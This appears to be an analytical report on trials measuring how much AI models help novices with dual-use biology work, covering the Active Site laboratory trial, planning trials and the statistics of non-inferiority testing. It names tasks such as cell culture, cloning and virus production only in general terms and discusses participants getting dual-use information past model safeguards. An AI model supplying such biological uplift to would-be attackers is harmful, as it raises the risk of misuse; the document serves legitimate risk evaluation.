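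The study's claim about safeguards is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information, and conclude that current safeguards barely hinder misuse. But the 89.6% are participants who did not mention such difficulty in their free-text comments. A language model classified those comments, and it recorded model refusals for 22% of the internet-only condition, where nobody was supposed to use a model. Either the classifier was wrong or some participants cheated. The published percentages for the model condition also fit fractions of 77, but the study had only 57 people, so the percentages probably count some people more than once.

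### Novices, experts and models on their own

The researchers had expert scores for four of the task sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% on virology troubleshooting against the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on human pathogens against 31.0%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

The comparison favored the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could use neither models nor colleagues. The result shows that novices with a chatbot and more time can match specialists on this kind of question, but not that they know as much or would do as well on problems the models couldn't answer.

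Models working alone often did better than novices using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, it scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. Novices would have scored much higher on average if they had copied that model's answers.

Novices had no way of knowing which model was best, and about half recorded uncertainty about which model's answer to trust. Most also tried to verify the models' answers. Checking is generally sensible, but it lowers the score of someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

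The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. The researchers interpret this as a benefit of people and models working together. The evidence is weak because the trial used only 18 of these questions, and a few participants found some of them posted in full online.

When a model alone outscores people using it, the gap is uplift that people haven't yet learned to obtain. The gap could shrink as users gain experience, even if the model never changes. A developer that relies on a trial with people should therefore also test the model alone on the same tasks and report both scores. If the model alone is far ahead, the measured uplift is probably too low an estimate for a decision that has to hold for several years.

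### Later trials

Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, biologists with doctorate-level training scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it. The difference was significant, although graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The second ratio is about 1.7, but an internet-only score of 0.37 caps the ratio at 2.7, so the smaller ratio doesn't show that the newer model helps less.

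Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a five-hour planning trial with 20 participants, which found no significant difference between the company's open-weight model, Beam, and a rival model, Kimi K3. One participant's score was far from the others. In a group of ten, one person who scores 50 points above everyone else raises the average by 5 points, so a single outlier can account for much of a result. Even if the two models performed equally well, that would not show how much either adds to internet access alone.

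Researchers have begun larger trials in other fields. For RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. In cybersecurity trials, volunteers can carry out the attack on a practice network, so researchers can see whether it worked instead of relying on an expert's guess.

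### Why a good plan is weak evidence

In biology, nobody can safely carry out the plans that volunteers write, so graders estimate whether each plan would work. Nobody checks these estimates against real results, so the marks may track the real chances of success closely or hardly at all.

Average marks also don't show how a project fails, because the same average can fit plans with very different chances of success. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a model raises the chance of completing each from 70% to 80%. The chance of completing all five nearly doubles, from 0.7⁵ (about 17%) to 0.8⁵ (about 33%). Now suppose the model raises four stages from 70% to 95%, but the last stays at 1% because it takes manual skill. The plan looks far better, but the overall chance is still below 1%.

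A written plan also does not test physical skill, which may limit attackers more than a lack of information does. During OpenAI's trial, its staff found that dangerous information was easier to get online than they had expected. Since bioterrorism has nonetheless remained rare, they thought laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the Active Site laboratory trial, which can be roughly compared with Zhang and colleagues' trial because both tested models from about the same period. Access to the models did not improve novices' completion of the main sequence of laboratory tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that the result is not very informative. Large gains in answering questions are compatible with small or uncertain gains in laboratory work.

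Mistakes also have more serious consequences in a laboratory. When participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. A confident mistake loses one mark on a questionnaire, but in a laboratory it might waste several weeks and use up the remaining materials, and a novice may not know which step went wrong.

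A planning trial can also underestimate how much a model helps, because the model might add little to an initial plan but a lot to later attempts in the laboratory. A developer that finds large uplift in planning has good reason to run a laboratory trial, or to apply safeguards without waiting for one.

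## Trials in the laboratory

By early 2026 few researchers had published tests of whether a model helps novices with physical laboratory work, and those tests had ten participants or fewer, were short, or both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a much larger trial, which Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025.

### How the Active Site trial worked

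The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, but half were studying a biological subject and probably knew some of the theory. The group was fairly close to the novices described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet-only group. The trial had 39 sessions of four hours each, or about four weeks of full-time work.

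The trial had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the genetic material in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from scratch. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three. The researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so people who failed at cloning could still try to produce the virus, but they had to keep cells alive first.

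Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as many times as they liked. Staff trained them in safety but gave no technical help.

The internet-only group could use search engines, videos, papers and textbooks, and read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on the laptops and the network. The model group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results mostly apply to models from the first half of 2025.

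The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the detailed analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. Participants knew which group they were in, but the assessors didn't. Two couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples together. Instruments measured the results, which avoided the risk that graders would recognize a model's prose style, as they may when grading written plans.

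The researchers changed some of the criteria. After the trial, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little DNA to make more. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to favor either one. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, but it had no authority over the design.

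### What the two groups completed

Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the core sequence.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

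None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059 in a one-sided test for a benefit from the models. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. This analysis leaves out 13 people from the model group and 12 from the internet-only group. Because those numbers are so similar, the exclusions probably didn't create the difference, but the plan was for the main analysis to include everyone.

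The result for the core sequence depends on a few people. In the internet-only group, 14 people succeeded at cloning and 9 at virus production. If these successes had been unrelated, fewer than two people would have managed both, but five did. A few able or persistent people evidently did well at everything, so the comparison partly reflects which group they happened to join. Active Site similarly notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

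The models also saved time in cell culture. The model group succeeded about six days earlier on average, counting people who never succeeded as finishing on the last day. Half of the model group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group had by day 45. People who succeeded typically needed three attempts with models and four without. There was no clear time saving on the other core tasks, where too few people succeeded for an average to mean much.

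The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps to see how far people got before they failed. A larger share of the model group completed each step except the last step of cloning, so the model group did better on 21 of the 22. Active Site's summary reports 16 of 17, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.

The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so one early lead can show up at every later step. The first step in each task was reporting that one had started. If having a model made people more willing to start, it would raise the later counts even without improving their technique. That would still matter for misuse, since a novice who never starts can't succeed, but it is different from helping people do better laboratory work.

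The researchers had also set an intermediate milestone for each task in advance. More of the model group than of the other group reached it in cell culture, cloning and measuring genetic material. In virus production, 13% of each group reached it. The virus milestone was a poor measure of partial progress, however, because 14 people in the model group produced enough virus to count as a success, but only 10 reached the milestone, which was supposed to be easier.

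### Planned, forecast and observed rates

Both the researchers and outside forecasters had expected far more people to finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median forecasts for the core sequence with the researchers' planning assumptions and the actual results.

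| Source of the figure | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but there were only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups of forecasters is rough. People who have done this work for years may find it hard to imagine how a beginner gets stuck.

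The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that models would help most with cloning, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, and hardly at all with cell culture, raising it from 53% to 58%. In the trial, fewer than a fifth of either group succeeded at cloning, and cell culture showed the largest difference between the groups. The paper describes cell culture success in the internet-only group as much higher than anticipated, but the observed rate was 55.3%, close to the planning figure of 53%.

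After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the internet-only group finished the core sequence. They thought a trial like this was relevant to the risk, but that a fivefold increase in novices' success would raise the risk by less than fivefold.

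### How participants used the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images. Both groups nonetheless named YouTube most often as a helpful resource. This is plausible because some skills, such as keeping a sample sterile, are easier to copy from a video than from a description. But each model was counted separately, so the model group's votes could have been split between three companies' products. The result therefore doesn't show that people found YouTube more helpful than the models combined.

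Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the model group came to think the models were helping them less, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model group's disappointment probably wasn't just a response to hard tasks.

Participants who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that the models were unhelpful, because people who are struggling tend to ask more questions, which could partly hide any benefit from using the models.

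In an exit survey, four people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI tools in up to a quarter of sessions. The true number may be higher, since some users may not have disclosed it. Excluding the four didn't change any of the conclusions. A few undisclosed users would hardly affect the cell culture result, where 42 participants in this group succeeded, but they could matter for the core sequence, where only five did.

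The transcripts suggest why the benefit differed between tasks. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For cloning, participants needed the models to analyze DNA sequences and recommend particular materials, and the models often did this incorrectly. The model group made its first requests for cloning materials sooner than the internet-only group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

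### Wrong advice in the cloning task

Before doing any cloning at the bench, participants had to work out on paper which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. This planning needs no manual skill, so a language model ought to be good at it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio reconstructed what happened from the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original data, 60 people in the model group had requested materials for cloning. Of these, 56 had requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so it looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but couldn't carry it out.

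However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 used an approach that could have worked.

| Result for the 77 people in the model group | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Wrong pieces or wrong method in the last attempt | 31 |
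| Workable approach, but no success | 17 |
| Success | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who seemed to know what to do succeeded (21%), compared with 12 of 29 (41%) on the new count.

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper bound on the success rate at the hands-on stage. A typical novice with the right design would probably succeed less often, for at least two reasons. First, looking only at the last attempt would misclassify someone who started with the right design, failed at the bench, and then switched to a wrong one. Second, the 29 people who found a workable approach were probably more careful or better informed than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even if they had been given the correct answer.

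The reanalysis undermines the claim that only a lack of hands-on skill held the model group back. In the cloning task, more people failed with an unworkable approach than with a workable one. Hands-on skill may still have mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach also failed. The reanalysis covers only cloning, and virus production, where 82% of the model group failed, may have had different obstacles.

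If all 31 people in the model group with an unworkable approach had been given the right one and had then done as well as the other 29, about 13 more would have succeeded. That would have raised the group's success rate at cloning from 16% to about 32%, compared with 18% for the internet-only group. If none of the 31 had managed the bench work, better advice would have left the rate at 16%.

Perfect cloning by everyone in the model group would also have had a limited effect on completion of the core sequence. Only 14 people in the group succeeded at virus production, which did not depend on their own cloning, so at most 14 (18%) could have finished the sequence. The risk ratio would then have been at most 2.8, instead of the observed 0.8. A model that also gave better advice on cell culture or virus production could have raised the ratio further.

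These counts describe only the model group, so they don't show whether the models made participants' results worse. In the internet-only group, which had no chatbot to mislead it, 14 of 76 people succeeded at cloning. Someone would need to classify that group's last attempts in the same way to find out whether wrong advice led people away from designs they would otherwise have found.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Both problems held novices back in 2025, so there is good reason to expect more uplift if the trial is repeated.

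Testing a newer model on these transcripts still can't establish how large the uplift would be. Each transcript records a person's questions in response to an older model's answers, and a better first answer would have led that person to ask different questions next. The person might also have ignored the correct advice, or followed it and run into a lab problem that no one in the 2025 trial got far enough to encounter. Only a new trial with its own internet-only group could measure the combined effect.

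### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some commentators saw the Active Site result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in how hard they are to acquire.

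They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a protocol reliably and recognize common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but maintain that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so a person's inexperience offers society little protection. The claim about the simplest route matters most to the argument and is the hardest for outsiders to check, because the supporting details would be dangerous to publish.

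The Active Site trial partly supports them. Without a teacher or a model, half of the internet-only group had learned to measure liquids accurately by about the third day, and more than half had succeeded at cell culture by the end. This fits the estimate of weeks without supervision. However, more than 80% of the group failed at cloning and 88% failed at virus production. Participants had only 156 hours, and a determined attacker could keep practicing.

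Jia and colleagues also point to how many people already have these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Most of these people presumably had teachers, working protocols and colleagues to ask, so the figures show that basic skills are easy to teach, but not necessarily easy to learn alone. A lone novice lacks a teacher, and a good enough model might fill that gap.

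The article draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is useful for describing what the work involves but less useful for estimating how beginners will fare. The virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey were also experienced, and their median forecast for the internet-only group was more than four times the actual rate.

For a capability threshold, it would be more useful to ask which step stops most novices and whether a model can get them past it. In cloning, one such step was choosing a design, which requires little tacit knowledge. Models can improve at that kind of problem without getting better at teaching people how to handle samples.

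### The Los Alamos pilot and other small studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* appeared in December 2025, two months before the Active Site results. It describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet.

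On the first attempt, three people in the model group and one in the internet-only group completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein for only three people in the model group and two in the internet-only group, so two people who had apparently finished had not made it.

With five people in each group, a gap of three to one or larger in the model's favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Expert staff also offered help to anyone who was stuck, including people in the internet-only group. This probably reduced the measured difference, because such help does much the same job as a good model. The pilot's results are consistent with substantial uplift or with none.

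Its observations of how people worked are more informative. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, which volunteers used by text, but the volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. Advice about a particular machine is hard to get right from general knowledge, and a novice can't easily tell when it is wrong.

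The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that very few people, or none, can complete without AI. In their own pilot, internet-only volunteers did too well to leave much room for improvement. But the Active Site trial shows the risk of following this advice. Few people in either the internet-only group or the model group finished its core sequence, so the comparison revealed little. Cell culture, which about half of the internet-only group completed, gave the clearest signal. A trial with several tasks of varying difficulty is safer, because nobody knows beforehand which tasks will leave room for uplift without being so hard that everyone fails.

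Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also run hands-on laboratory studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes these studies and the Los Alamos pilot as very small or short. Studies of that size can reveal practical problems with a task or a model, but they can't show whether uplift is above or below a margin.

### Testing newer models

No laboratory trial comparing novices with access to 2026 models to an internet-only group appears to have been published yet. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for METR, explains that such trials are slow and expensive. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of focused work. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial, and a company typically has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

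The METR author considers finding people who can run such a trial well a bigger obstacle than money. The LAB-Bench question set cost an estimated $2.9 million. Once a team has recruited participants, adding another model costs comparatively little. The author therefore proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run in between.

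Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial. The median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% in 2030. These figures may be too low, because the forecasters had seen the 2025 results but not the reanalysis. They may also have overcorrected after overestimating the models' usefulness the first time.

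Developers are also testing models on laboratory problems without human participants. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Novices badly need help interpreting ambiguous images and failed experiments, so progress on these tasks could translate into uplift. But even when an agent can read an image correctly, the novice still has to provide a usable one and act on the answer.

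A six-monthly schedule also depends on developers being able to respond to what a trial finds. If a trial shows that a hosted model gives more help than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards. METR's author thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. A developer that has published a model's weights can't tighten the safeguards afterwards, so it would need the evidence before release.

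## Reading a difference that is not statistically significant

In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 77 people who had access to models and 5 of the 76 who had only the internet completed the core sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* concludes in its abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. Whether the counts support this depends on how large a substantial increase would be.

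The risk ratio is (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the trial does not show uplift. It also includes 2, so the trial does not rule out that the models doubled novices' success rate, though it does rule out a tripling. The abstract's conclusion is therefore sound if an increase must be at least a tripling to count as substantial, but not if a doubling is enough.

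If the true ratio were 2.62, the counts would fit best with about 3% of novices succeeding with the internet alone and about 8% with models. Multiplying the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate by 2.62 gives 17% with models, which is higher than the data support because the internet-only group may also have been lucky. The measured success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

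A rise of 6.9 points is far less than most people expected. The researchers had planned for a rise of 21.6 points, and the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected were 15 points apart. METR's post on the trial calls the result very informative, which is true for anyone who expected a large effect but much less so for someone who was worried about a doubling. The post also says the trial is valuable for establishing how well novices do without AI, but 5 successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%.

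The p-value for the core sequence is 0.76, so the result would be unsurprising if the models had no effect. It would also not be very surprising if they had doubled the success rate, because a ratio as low as the one observed would then occur about 7% of the time.

### Two tests with opposite burdens of proof

Active Site ran a superiority test, which starts from the assumption that the model adds nothing and requires strong evidence to reject it. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that uplift is at least as large as the margin, and requires strong evidence to reject that. If *R* is the true risk ratio and *M* the margin, the tests work as follows:

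- Superiority: assume *R* ≤ 1, and conclude that there is uplift if the whole interval is above 1.
- Non-inferiority: assume *R* ≥ *M*, and rule out the margin if the whole interval is below *M*.

Medical researchers use the second kind to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one, as Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. In an uplift trial, internet-only access corresponds to the cheaper treatment, so the researchers have to show that people without the model do almost as well as people with it. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) describes such trials as an extension of conventional superiority trials. A reader can therefore apply both tests to the same interval, and the table shows both results for each outcome in the Active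 Site trial.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Shows uplift | Rules out a doubling | Rules out a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | no | no | yes |
| Measuring out liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | no | yes | yes |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | no | yes | yes |
| Cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | no | yes | yes |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | no | no | no |
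| Measuring genetic material | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | no | no | no |

None of the six results is statistically significant, but they support very different conclusions. The trial gives good evidence that these models did not double the success rate for cloning, but its result for virus production is compatible with anything from a modest decrease in the success rate to a tripling. The results for measuring liquids and cell culture are less informative than they look, because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at each task, and a rate above 50% cannot double.

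*A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes a result as potentially indeterminate when the interval includes both no effect and the margin. With a margin of 2, the core sequence result is indeterminate, but the same nine successes pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3. For this reason, *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* says researchers should specify and justify the margin before the study. Active Site didn't set a margin because a superiority test doesn't need one.

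One way to address this is to report the smallest margin that the data would rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this. The following table gives that margin for the core sequence.

| If the true risk ratio were | Chance of a result at least this low |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 2.2 | 5% |
| 2.62 | 2.5% |
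| 3 | 1.4% |

The smallest margin the trial rules out is therefore about 2.2 at the one-sided 5% level Active Site used to test for uplift, or 2.62 with a 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% at each end. Which limit to use depends on how much risk of error the reader accepts. The reporting guidelines quoted in *Non-inferiority trials* pair a one-sided 5% test with a 90% interval, but call the choice of that level "open to question". A doubling remains possible under both limits. At the 0.005 level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel causal claims, the limit would be about 3.6, so the trial wouldn't rule out a tripling either.

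The limit is worth reporting even when a study passes its own margin. *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes an HIV trial with a margin of 12 percentage points, in which the new drug was at most 4.7 points worse than the old one. The trial's abstract reported that the drug met the criterion, but 4.7 is the more useful number. A developer with a margin of 5 could truthfully report that the Active Site result is below it, but readers with a margin of 3 would need the limit itself, 2.62, to see that the result is below theirs too.

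The choice between the tests matters most when a trial is small. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that removing participants makes a nonsignificant result more likely without making the two groups any more alike. If a policy requires safeguards only once a trial shows uplift, a developer benefits from running a small trial. A small trial is of little use to the developer if the policy instead requires safeguards unless a trial rules out the margin. The Active Site result would not require safeguards under the first policy, but it would under the second with a margin of 2.

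Amazon's rule for material uplift requires evidence that uplift exists, and a model that does not meet all of the rule's conditions is classified as providing no material uplift, just like a model with no effect. For chemical weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports no material uplift, but it also reports that a gain in the operational side of revised plans approached the threshold.

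A non-inferiority test is easier to pass when the trial is badly run. Axelsson warns that poor adherence can hide a real difference and make the treatments look equivalent. In an uplift trial, this could happen if the internet-only group secretly used chatbots or the model group barely used theirs. Two of the 77 people in Active Site's model group left within 48 hours without using the models at all. A developer that relies on a non-inferiority test should therefore have to show that the model group used the model reasonably well.

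### Why low success rates destroy power

The width of the interval depends mainly on how many people succeed, not on how many take part. When success is rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is roughly

√(1/*a* + 1/*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes in the two groups. With 4 and 5 successes, this is 0.67, so the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 3.7 on either side of the estimate. If the researchers' planning assumptions had been right, about 31 people in the model group and 14 in the internet-only group would have succeeded, and the factor would have been less than 2.

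The researchers recalculated the trial's power using the internet-only group's actual success rate. They found about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3.

An odds ratio is not a risk ratio. With *p*₁ and *p*₀ again standing for the success rates with and without the model,

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)].

If the baseline success rate is 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 raises it to 12.3%, which is a risk ratio of 1.9. An odds ratio of 3 raises it to 17.4%, a risk ratio of 2.7. For cell culture, where the baseline is 55.3%, an odds ratio of 2 raises the success rate to 71%, a risk ratio of only 1.3.

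The figure of 36% is probably too high, because the researchers analyzed the main outcome with Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the usual approximations when there are few successes. With that test, the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 is roughly 23%. Given five successes in the internet-only group, a significant result would have required at least 13 in the model group, which is an observed risk ratio of almost 2.6. The trial could therefore have detected a true doubling only if chance had made the effect look larger than it was.

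The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test and the 0.842 to 80% power. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%,

*n* = 6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 250.

That is more than three times the size of Active Site's groups, and Fisher's exact test would require about 280. The same doubling is much easier to detect when more people succeed:

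| Success with the internet alone | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,820 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 250 |
| 18.8% | 37.6% | 68 |
| 30% | 60% | 31 |

The second-to-last row starts from the rate the researchers had planned for. They expected a slightly larger effect and wanted 90% power, so they needed about 75 people per group. The plan was reasonable, and the trial would still have had about a three-in-four chance of a significant result if the outside forecasters' median rates had been correct.

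The trial was too small for a non-inferiority test to reliably rule out a doubling of the success rate. Even if the models made no difference, ruling that out with 80% power from a starting rate of 6.6% would take about 380 people per group. With 76 or 77 per group, the chance was about one in three. The researchers suggest larger pilot studies, to estimate success rates better, or longer trials, to give more people time to finish. The table shows why a longer trial might help more than a bigger one, although the risk ratio could also shrink if the internet-only group caught up.

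Statistical power is most useful for planning a trial. Once the trial is over, the confidence interval gives a better idea of which differences the data rule out, because it is calculated from the observed successes.

### When nobody succeeds

A harder task might have produced no successes at all. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* people fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

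(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of n people succeed at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on their true success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If all 77 people in the model group had failed, their true success rate could still have been as high as 3.9%. With ten people, the approximation gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%, so a pilot in which nobody succeeds is compatible with a true success rate of one in four among novices using the model.

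If nobody succeeds in either group, the trial limits how large the difference between their success rates could be, but not how large the risk ratio could be. For example, the true rates might be 3% with the model and 0.01% without it, a ratio of 300. A developer that defines its margin as a ratio therefore can't tell from this result whether the model exceeds it, however large the trial.

The limit on the success rate may not be reassuring either. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 novices could complete a task with its model, a developer would need about 3,000 people in the model group, even if none of them succeeded. A laboratory trial is unlikely to be that large, so the developer would have to split the task into steps that more people can complete and estimate the overall rate from the results on those steps.

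### Getting more from the same participants

Active Site used several methods to learn more from its 153 participants. Some were part of the plan and others came later.

| Analysis | When the researchers chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the core sequence | before the trial | risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Fisher's exact test in place of a simpler test | during or after the trial, before they knew who was in which group | p = 0.76 |
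| An intermediate milestone in each task | before the trial | no significant differences |
| Only people who attended at least 35 sessions | before they knew who was in which group | cell culture 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| Progress through 22 steps | not among the planned analyses that the paper lists | 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task |
| Pooled model of all five tasks | after seeing the results | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a typical task |

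It matters whether researchers planned an analysis before seeing the results because, with enough measures, one group will do better on some by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers not to explore new measures after the first ones show no significant difference. That advice is too strict if it rules out all unplanned analyses, since they can suggest what to test next. But an unplanned result is weaker evidence than the same result from a planned analysis, so researchers should say it was unplanned, as Active Site did with its pooled model.

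Counting the people who reach an intermediate step gives more successes to compare than counting only those who finish. In the cloning task, 14 people in the internet-only group and 12 in the model group succeeded, but 18 and 22 reached the milestone of one nearly correct product. The risk ratio for the model group relative to the internet-only group was 0.85 for success and 1.21 for the milestone, where the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.06.

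The analysis of the 22 steps measures how far people get, but a threshold about producing a weapon concerns whether they finish. A model might help many people reach the middle of a task without helping anyone complete it. The analysis also gives odds ratios for getting further, which readers can't compare with a margin stated as a ratio of success rates. It makes it more likely that the models provide some benefit, but gives little information about how large the benefit is on the core sequence.

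The researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a rough prior range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. They assumed that the effects of AI access on different tasks are related, so the model moves each task's estimate toward the average. The model also accounts for differences in participants' skill.

For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI access multiplies success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value is inside this interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The credible interval's upper end matches that of the trial's own interval for the core sequence by coincidence, since the two intervals describe different things.

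For the core sequence, the pooled estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio was 0.79, and the estimate rose above 1 only because the model group did better on other tasks, especially cell culture. Pooling the tasks this way is reasonable if AI models help with laboratory work in general, but less so if they help with cell culture and give bad advice on cloning, as the chat transcripts suggest. The researchers compared four versions of the statistical model and chose the one that best predicted data it had not been fitted to. The four versions gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks.

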